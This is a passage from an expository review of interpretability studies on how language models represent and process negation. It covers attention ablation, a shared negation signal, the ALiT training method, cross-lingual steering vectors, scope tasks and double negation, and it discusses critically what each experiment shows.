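If the middle layers bring in the right meaning, something else must outweigh it when the model answers incorrectly. Disabling attention around layer 17 of Llama raised accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it in much later layers made little difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to *shortcut* heads, which favour words that often occur near the words in the prompt. For example, "frog" often occurs near "amphibian", with or without a "not" between them.

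They then disabled attention at the last token from a given layer onward. The table gives the best result for each of the six models.

| Model | Disabled from layer | Accuracy on negated prompts | Accuracy after disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17 of 32 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 23 of 28 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 28 of 36 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 of 42 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 18 of 32 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
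| OLMo 2 | 21 of 32 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal at these settings, so the intervention did not simply weaken every prediction. It also needed no training. However, the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they report results on, which makes the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new prompts.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' poor accuracy to late attention, but the table shows only that disabling it removed between 18 and 38% of the errors. About a third of the answers were still wrong. Either the remaining errors have another cause, or disabling whole layers also removes something useful.

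### Repeated answers in newer models

Yoon and colleagues found similar failures in October 2026 in models that people use as assistants. They converted questions from six existing benchmarks into 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer to the second question. The benchmarks cover facts, logical reasoning and pictures, and the negations are "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

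| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was of the right kind in 87 to 98% of cases. They might answer "Paris" instead of "Madrid", but rarely "football".

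A model may sometimes repeat an answer even though it understands "not". Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably treat the word as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous but chose not to require them to sound natural. Ettinger's results suggest that naturalness matters, so the rates in the table may overstate how often these models miss a negation in ordinary text.

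When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually replies "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their original answer less often when it was also the favourite.

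### A shared signal for negation

Yoon and colleagues analysed successful cases, in which Gemma 3 12B had given a suitable alternative. They measured each intervention by how much it changed the gap between the log probabilities of the new answer and the original one. An effect of 0% leaves the gap as it was in the negated question, and 100% returns it to its value in the original question.

Replacing what attention carried directly from "not" to the end of the prompt had an effect of only 1.3%. Replacing what it carried from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", had an effect of 15.1% in layers 8 to 11. Replacing what it carried from those words to the end of the prompt had an effect of 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. So "not" first changes the representation of the phrase it applies to, and attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the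 prompt. *How Language Models Compute Negation* describes the same order in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and concludes that negation is not a separate switch that reverses the answer at the last moment.

Yoon and colleagues measured activations at the end of the prompt and subtracted the activation for each original question from the activation for its negated version. The resulting vectors were very similar across questions. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean vector was 0.853. The researchers call this common direction the *negation signal*.

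Removing the signal from the negated question brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, with the largest effect near layer 25, so the signal influences the answer and does more than record that the word "not" is present. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it at layer 24 had no effect, and the effect was largest at layer 13. In Qwen3.5 9B, removing it at layer 24 brought back the original answer in only 12% of cases.

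The original questions have no extra word where the negated ones have "not", so the signal may partly reflect the added word or the oddness of the question. A comparison with "What is indeed the capital of Spain?", like the one in the study by Zhou and colleagues, would show how much of the signal is specific to negation.

### How Gemma 3 arrives at another answer

The signal is almost the same for every question, so it cannot itself specify "Paris". Yoon and colleagues found three changes in later layers that together produce an alternative.

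Some attention heads normally help to retrieve the original answer by attending to "Spain", but they attend to it less under negation. In one head in layer 31, the share of attention on such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general. Certain MLP neurons raise the scores of particular cities. Within a category, they tend to raise the same few candidates even when the original answer is different.

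According to Yoon and colleagues, the model weakens its support for "Madrid" and strengthens its support for a favoured city, rather than using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. The favoured city is usually a correct answer to the negated question, but only because most cities are not the capital of the country in question.

The researchers tested the parts by resetting them to the values they had without negation. The table shows the changes in log probability, where +1 means an answer became about 2.7 times as likely.

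| Part returned to its original value | Original answer | Alternative | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the layer-31 head takes from "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| Five selected heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| 256 selected neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| The five heads and 256 neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |

Randomly chosen heads had an effect of 2.1% and randomly chosen neurons 0.1%, so the selected heads and neurons clearly matter. But together they account for only about a third of the change, and the head that best illustrates reduced retrieval contributes very little alone. The five selected heads also include some that support the category, so their combined effect of 21.4% is not a measure of suppression.

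The neurons don't fit neatly into one role either. Doubling the change that negation had caused in them lowered the log probability of the original answer by 8.26, but it also lowered that of the alternative by 1.06. Neurons that appear to promote "Paris" can therefore help make it more likely than "Madrid" mainly by lowering the probability of "Madrid".

A further experiment linked the selected heads and neurons to the negation signal. In successful cases from two factual benchmarks, removing the signal restored the original answer 56.6% of the time. When the researchers also held these heads and neurons at their normal values for the negated question, the figure fell to 17.4%, so much of the signal's effect on the answer passes through them.

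### Why the original answer returns

When Gemma repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were smaller, and too weak to correct it. Attention from the layer-31 head to words like "Spain" fell from 38.1% to only 17.2%. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons made the model give a different answer in 41% of 606 failed cases. Removing what five suppression heads took from "Spain" did so in only 5%, and combining both interventions did so in 42%.

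Yoon and colleagues suggest that it is too weak when the model has strong support for its original answer, which would explain why confident answers return more often. Their most direct test does not confirm this. In the original questions, they removed what the suppression heads took from words like "Spain" and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. If unusually strong retrieval caused the failures, this drop should have been larger for questions the model later failed under negation. It was slightly smaller, though the difference could have been due to chance. The extra support may come from other parts of the model, but so far the link with confidence is only correlational.

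### Training a larger correction

This diagnosis led to a training method that Yoon and colleagues call ALiT. It exaggerates the change that the model already makes under negation, and does so more when the model was confident. If $z$ is the list of scores for possible first words of the answer to the original question, and $z^{\text{neg}}$ the list for the negated one, the target is

$$\tilde{z} = z + \beta\,(z^{\text{neg}} - z), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

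With $\beta = 1$, the target equals the model's existing scores under negation. The method uses the smallest $\beta$, up to a limit of 20, for which some other word outscores the original answer by as much as the original answer had outscored the runner-up.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7. "Madrid" originally led by 4, so "Paris" now has to lead by 4. Each unit of $\beta$ lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 1, which gives

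$$(6 + \beta) - (10 - 2\beta) = 4, \qquad \beta = \tfrac{8}{3}$$

The targets are then about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Paris" had started at 9 and changed by the same amount, it would already lead by 2 under negation, more than the required 1, so the target would not change. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to the model's answers to the original questions.

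The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The share of changed answers on new PopQA questions rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table compares methods on the other five benchmarks, which the model had not trained on. The second column combines the share of answers that changed with the share of changed answers that were of the right kind. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category.

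| Training | Changed answers | Changed to the right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 45% | 80% |
| ALiT | 85% | 83% | 76% |
| Imitating a given alternative | 87% | 86% | 39% |
| Penalising the original answer | 89% | 52% | 84% |
| Preferring a given alternative to the original | 99% | 52% | 84% |

Penalising the original answer often led to replies of the wrong kind, which shows that avoiding "Madrid" is not enough. Imitation gave slightly more suitable answers than ALiT, but the model had largely learned to repeat a few stock answers. When the original answer was itself the stock answer, imitation reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%, whereas ALiT raised it to 40%. ALiT had little effect on general ability, as the average score on four other tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

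ALiT strengthens the existing correction but does not fully remove its weakness. A model that used its knowledge of the original answer to exclude that answer should do equally well whether or not the original is the favourite.

### Construction or suppression?

Zhou and colleagues find that models mainly build a meaning for the negated phrase. Yoon and colleagues find that models suppress the original answer and promote a favourite answer instead. The two studies use different prompts, models and methods, and the prompts probably explain more of the difference in findings than the models or methods do.

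"Not a gas" narrows the possibilities to solids and liquids, so the model has a useful meaning to build. "Not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite and excludes only one city, so a habitual answer such as "Paris" works nearly every time. The prompt about amphibians also names the category to exclude, whereas the question about Spain never mentions "Madrid". The model has to retrieve that name before it can become a likely answer, so reducing retrieval is an effective way to avoid answering "Madrid".

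Differences in reading position explain less, because both studies examine the last token of the prompt and both find that "not" first affects the phrase it applies to. The layers are also similar where the studies overlap, on Llama 3.1 8B. The crucial attention was near layer 14 in the base version, and removing the negation signal worked best at layer 13 in the chat version. Negation seems to reach the end of the prompt at about the same depth in both versions, even though one study used unfinished sentences and the other mostly questions.

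The studies concentrate on different stages after that. Zhou and colleagues found their main evidence for construction in attention outputs around layer 14 and looked only briefly at the later MLPs. Yoon and colleagues selected heads and neurons from the layers after the negation signal. The late features that raise "Windows" for "not open source" resemble the neurons that raise "Paris". Gemma might likewise build some general meaning before its neurons select a city, but the experiments on Gemma were not designed to find it.

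The measures also make it harder to separate construction from suppression. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the others. Suppose "Madrid" has a probability of 90%, "Paris" 5% and all other answers together 5%. If a head lowers only the score of "Madrid" by 3, the probability of "Madrid" falls to 31% and that of "Paris" rises to 35%, even though the score of "Paris" hasn't changed. The logit lens avoids this problem because it shows scores before they are converted to probabilities, but it misses effects that pass through later layers.

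The explanations of failure are similar because the model repeats the original answer whenever that answer's lead without negation, $s$, is larger than the amount $c$ by which "not" reduces it. In the frog example, $s$ was 5 and $c$ was 4, so "frog" kept a lead of 1. Disabling late attention can repair the answer by removing support for "frog", and doubling the neurons' changes can repair it by increasing the correction. A successful repair therefore does not show whether the support was too strong or the correction too weak.

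"Solid" may be part of a meaning the model builds from "not gas", or it may be the model's default state of matter under negation. The logit lens examples fit both explanations. Researchers could test between them by keeping the category fixed and changing only what "not" excludes, using "not a gas", "not a liquid" and "not a solid" in otherwise identical prompts. If the model builds a meaning each time, the middle layers should raise the two remaining states and lower the excluded one. If it relies on a default, they should keep raising "solid", even after "not a solid".

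## Steering and generalisation: whether models have one reusable "not"

Anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this *systematicity* in 1988. They argued that only structured representations can guarantee it, though a system without them may still answer many individual questions correctly. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) applies the argument to language models. A systematic model would use the same "not" with new words, in new languages and in new sentence structures.

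A model could pass some of these tests without a *general operation* for negation, which would turn any meaning into its negation and, if applied twice, restore the original. It might have only a *general marker*, the same signal in its activations that a clause is negated, whatever the clause is about. Or it might have learned separate cases, such as that "not happy" is close to "sad", and fail on unfamiliar ones.

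### One direction for several languages

Nguyen and colleagues looked for a shared negation direction in six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each of four languages, they had another language model write 350 pairs of short sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The English pairs use only forms like "is not" and "will not", because changing "finished" to "did not finish" would alter the verb as well.

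The researchers computed each language's direction as the difference between the mean activations for the negated and affirmative sentences in 150 pairs. Activations at the first token of the negated verb or adjective gave the best results. They used another 100 pairs to choose the layer and steering strength, and the last 100 for testing. No verb or adjective appears in more than one of these groups, so a direction that worked only for words in the first two groups would fail the test.

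The researchers added the direction, multiplied by 2, 4 or 6, to every token of a test sentence at one layer while the model translated it. To remove a negation, they subtracted the direction. They counted a flip if the translation changed polarity, was in the right language, was not broken or repetitive, and kept the rest of the content. They left out sentences whose polarity the model did not preserve without steering. For Gemma 3 4B, human judges agreed with this automatic scoring in 96.5% of 800 cases.

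The table gives the success rate for additions, then for removals, as percentages. The models translated the English sentences into Vietnamese and all the others into English.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
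| Qwen3 4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

Random vectors of the same length typically added no negations but removed up to 8% of existing ones. A random disturbance can therefore make a model drop a "not", but inserting one requires a more specific change.

A direction from one language also worked on the others. The average success rate across language pairs was between 80 and 95% in every model, both for adding and for removing negations. Some pairs did much worse. Llama's French direction removed only 43% of English negations, and French directions added negations to only 45–81% of Vietnamese sentences, depending on the model.

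In the three models tested further, the English direction flipped at least 86% of sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. On 216 longer sentences adapted from a translation benchmark, it added negations 84 to 95% of the time in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, but only 58 to 86% in Llama. These last figures may be slightly too high, because the AI judge that scored them was more lenient than human judges. Even so, the direction's success with new verbs and languages is good evidence for a general negation marker rather than separately learned cases.

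Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has its own direction, and steering with a single one can have almost the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues looked for features that were more active in negated sentences and steered with them one at a time. Few had much effect, but across the four main languages, the best one in Gemma 3 4B flipped 91 to 97% of sentences, the best in Qwen3.5 9B flipped 93 to 99%, and the best in Llama flipped 57 to 92%.

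Gemma's feature is active mainly on negating words such as "not" and the Vietnamese *không*, so steering with it may have much the same effect as adding the word "not" to the sentence. Llama's feature is active mostly on the other tokens in a negated sentence, and Qwen's is active on both kinds of token.

### How a fixed vector can reverse a sentence

No fixed shift can turn both "good" and "bad" into their opposites along a sentiment direction, yet adding one fixed vector reverses most translations. Both can be true if the vector changes only a marker, which later layers combine with the rest of the sentence. Let $s$ be the sentiment of an adjective, and let the marker $g$ be 0 in an affirmative clause and 1 in a negated one. Suppose a later layer computes

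$$y = s(1-2g)$$

Steering raises the marker $g$ from 0 to 1 without changing the sentiment $s$. The output $y$ changes from 2 to −2 for "good", where $s = 2$, and from −2 to 2 for "bad", where $s = -2$. The same steering moves the output in opposite directions because the later layer multiplies the marker by the sentiment. A projection onto the sentiment direction at the steered layer would show persistence, even though the output changes sign.

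Translation does not always require a model to combine the meaning of "not" with the meaning of what it negates. To turn "She is happy" into the Vietnamese for "She is not happy", a model only has to keep track of the negation marker and write *không* in the right place. It does not have to work out what "not happy" means, so high flip rates in translation are weak evidence that the model has combined the two meanings.

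The models sometimes translated Chinese sentences containing the negating word *bù* with English words such as "unwilling", "unclear" or "dissatisfied", so reversing the meaning required more than deleting a "not". Nguyen and colleagues found 44 such translations across the six models. Subtracting the negation direction reversed 30 of them (68.2%), for example by changing "unwilling to participate" to "want to participate". The marker can thus affect which word the model chooses.

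However, the Chinese sentences all contained an explicit negation, so the result does not show that the direction represents the negative prefix when a model reads "unwilling". The researchers leave such prefixes, and words like "fail" and "lack", to future work. The success rate was also lower than the 95 to 98% for Chinese negations that the models translated with "not".

Experiments on questions provide better evidence that later layers use a marker. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted their negation signal at the last token of the prompt, this changed the model's final choice of word and also moved the outputs of later attention and MLP layers back towards their values for the original question.

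The signal is general in this case, but the way those layers respond to it looks partly like a learned habit. A general operation would move the activations away from whichever answer the question excluded. Yoon and colleagues identified the part of the activation space that controls the choice among answers of the same kind, and found that negation tended to shift the activations there towards the model's favourite answer.

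### Applying "not" to the right words

A reusable "not" also has to apply to the right part of a sentence. The translation experiments cannot test this, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the scope themselves. Their short sentences have only one clause. In the longer ones, they identified the main clause beforehand and added the vector only to its tokens. They also excluded verbs such as "think" and "believe", which make the scope of a negation harder to determine.

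"The film that won was good" would be a better test. Adding the vector only at "won" should produce a translation of "The film that did not win was good", and adding it only at "good" should produce a translation of "The film that won was not good". If the translation were the same in both cases, the vector would mark the sentence as negated without specifying which clause.

Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether two small models could recognise the scope of a negation, meaning the words it applies to, in sentences from reviews. One task was to name the negating word, and another was to identify its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". Each prompt contained ten solved examples but no instructions. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a simple rule.

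| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (everything from the negating word on) |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (the same) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (the last word of the sentence) |
| Label each token as inside or outside | 0% | 0% | 55.7% (everything from the negating word on) |

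Only Qwen clearly beat the rule, and only when it copied out or bracketed the scope. Its accuracy ranged from 0 to 76% across formats, so it had not learned a notion of scope that it could apply to all of them.

The researchers then tried to condense the ten examples into a single vector that would make the model do the task without them. They built a *function vector* by averaging the output of each of the ten most influential attention heads and summing the averages, then added it to the activations for a new prompt. They also tried a *task vector*, an activation from a prompt that contained examples, which they used to replace the activation at the new prompt's last token. They tested only sentences that the model had answered correctly with examples. At the best layers, the vectors reproduced about 80 to 90% of the correct answers for the negating word, but only 0 to 50% for its scope.

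The success with negating words may be weaker evidence than it looks, because "not" is the correct answer for 64.7% of the full test set, and a vector that only made the model write "not" would also do well. The failures with scope are also hard to interpret, because most of these tasks require an answer of several tokens, and a model might use scope correctly in translation without being able to put brackets around it. So although the study found no general operation for scope, it did not rule one out.

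### Negation and antonyms

"The engineer did not complete the project" and "The engineer abandoned the project" both contradict "The engineer completed the project". A model might represent only this shared relation, or also the different changes that produce it. *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) tested this in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

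The models had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers made 300 examples for each of six kinds of change to the second sentence, 1,800 in all. Adding a negation, substituting an antonym or changing a quantifier, such as "some" to "no", was meant to create a contradiction. Substituting a more general, more specific or related term was meant to create a neutral pair, in which the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. Some labels are wrong. For example, "The company hired three new engineers last month" and "The company fired new engineers" are labelled a contradiction, but both could be true.

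For each example, they subtracted the activation at the last token before the change from the activation after it. For each kind of change, they then found the four directions along which these differences varied most, which together define that kind's *subspace*. A classifier based on the subspaces distinguished the six kinds of change with 85 to 99% accuracy, depending on the model and the part of it they measured.

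Distinguishing contradictions from neutral sentences would already help with this task. Among only the three kinds of change that create contradictions, average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 33.3% by chance. The two analyses must have used different set-ups, because a classifier that got only 53.9% of the contradictions right could score at most 77% overall, so the size of the distinction is uncertain. Some of the distinction may also come from sentence length, since negated sentences were typically two tokens longer than the originals, while substituting an antonym usually left the length unchanged.

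The subspaces themselves overlap. Aljaafari and colleagues measured how specific each one is with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean squared projection of its own changes}}{\text{mean squared projection of the other changes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a subspace captures other kinds of change as well as its own. The average was 1.03 for negation and 1.96 for quantifiers, and both negation and antonyms fell below 1 in several cases. Negation and antonyms affect the activations somewhat differently, but they do not have separate subspaces.

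The effect of steering varied widely between models. At the best layer and strength, adding the average difference for negation changed the model's answer to "contradiction" in 96% of cases for Phi-3, 56% for Qwen3 1.7B, 6% for Qwen2.5 3B and almost none for Gemma 3 4B. Yet Nguyen and colleagues added negations to 98% of English sentences in the same Gemma model.

Steering strength may explain part of the difference. Aljaafari and colleagues used vectors of length 5, 10 or 20 in every model, although the squared projections were up to 77 times as large in Gemma as in Phi-3. A push that was strong in Phi-3 may therefore have been weak in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the push to each model's response to "not".

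Even successful steering is ambiguous here, because a vector can push a model towards the answer "contradiction" without negating anything. The study is some evidence for a marker of negation that overlaps with other signs of contradiction, but not for a separate negation operation.

### Applying "not" twice

A general negation operation should cancel itself out when applied twice. If each "not" instead added the same marker $m$ to the activations, two negations would add $2m$. Since two negations restore the original polarity, later layers would have to treat $2m$ as the absence of negation.

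The translation experiments do not test this, because the researchers added the direction to affirmative sentences and subtracted it from negated ones. A general operation would reverse both kinds of sentence with the same intervention.

In *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) tested repeated negation in BERT-large. They trained a small network, the Negator, to take the activation of a verb in an affirmative sentence, such as "buy" in "Sam will buy a new car", and produce BERT's activation for the same verb in "Sam will not buy a new car". A second network, the Affirmator, learned the reverse. They trained both networks on 11,708 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 2,927 pairs with different verbs.

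The Negator worked on the new verbs. A separate polarity probe, which was about 96% accurate on BERT's own activations, classified 99.9% of the Negator's outputs as negated. In 81.5% of cases, BERT's most likely word was the same for the Negator's output as for the real negated activation.

However, the Negator's outputs were less similar to the real negated activations than its affirmative inputs were. The outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the real negated activations, while the inputs had a similarity of 0.96. The Negator changed other information as well as the polarity.

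When Kletz and colleagues applied the Negator to verbs that were already negated, the probe still classified 99.9% of the results as negated. The Affirmator likewise left affirmative verbs affirmative. Each network sets the polarity to one value, whereas a general negation operation would reverse it.

This finding is stronger evidence about the two networks than about BERT. The Negator's training examples included no negated verbs to convert, so it was not trained to make them affirmative. A network trained in both directions might have learned to reverse either polarity, since the probe shows that polarity is easy to read from the activations. The researchers also did not measure BERT's activations for real double negations, such as "It is not true that Sam will not buy a new car".

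On one set of negated facts, BERT's top answer was the original, now incorrect one 57.7% of the time. Applying a version of the Negator once to the activation at the blank lowered this to 54.5%, and applying it five times lowered it to 19.8%. But many of the new answers made no sense, such as "Birds cannot property".

None of these experiments puts a negation under another word that reverses polarity, such as "doubt". A useful test would be to add the translation direction only to the inner clause of "I doubt that she is happy". The result should mean "I doubt that she is not happy", which suggests that she is happy.

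### Control and normal use

Successfully steering a model along a direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a steering vector as a "control handle" and argues that treating it as a variable in the model's own computation requires more evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about a direction that controls refusals. In the translation experiments, the push was two to six times the average effect of a real "not" on the verb and was the same at every token, so ordinary text may never produce such activations.

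Several different vectors can also have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits, such as formality, and found that shifting steering vectors at right angles to their original direction made no detectable difference to behaviour.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results for the two larger Gemma models, a single dimension accounted for 84 to 93% of the squared length of the negation directions. Removing that dimension and scaling the rest back to the original length changed the flip rates by only about half a percentage point on average. A vector that keeps a share $f$ of its squared length has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{f}$ with the original, which here is only 0.26 to 0.40. Two quite different directions therefore steered about equally well, so we cannot tell from the flip rates which one the model uses.

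The same dimension had made the directions from different languages look almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Without it, the average was about 0.65, which still indicates that the languages share much, but not all, of their representation of negation.

The best reply to the objection is evidence from ordinary processing. The direction comes from differences that "not" makes in real sentences, and the single features are active in such sentences without any intervention. Yoon and colleagues also removed a signal that negated questions had already produced, subtracting only its average natural size. The removal affected the answer, so the signal contributes to how the model normally answers such questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why one vector is so effective. Steering works better when the differences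 between paired examples point in similar directions, as they do for negated questions.

This reply is incomplete because the two studies may have found different signals. Yoon and colleagues measured theirs at the end of a question, and Nguyen and colleagues at a verb in a sentence to be translated. Both studies tested four of the same models, so researchers could take the direction found in the translation study, subtract it from a model's activations on "What is not the capital of Spain?", and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" back to "Madrid".
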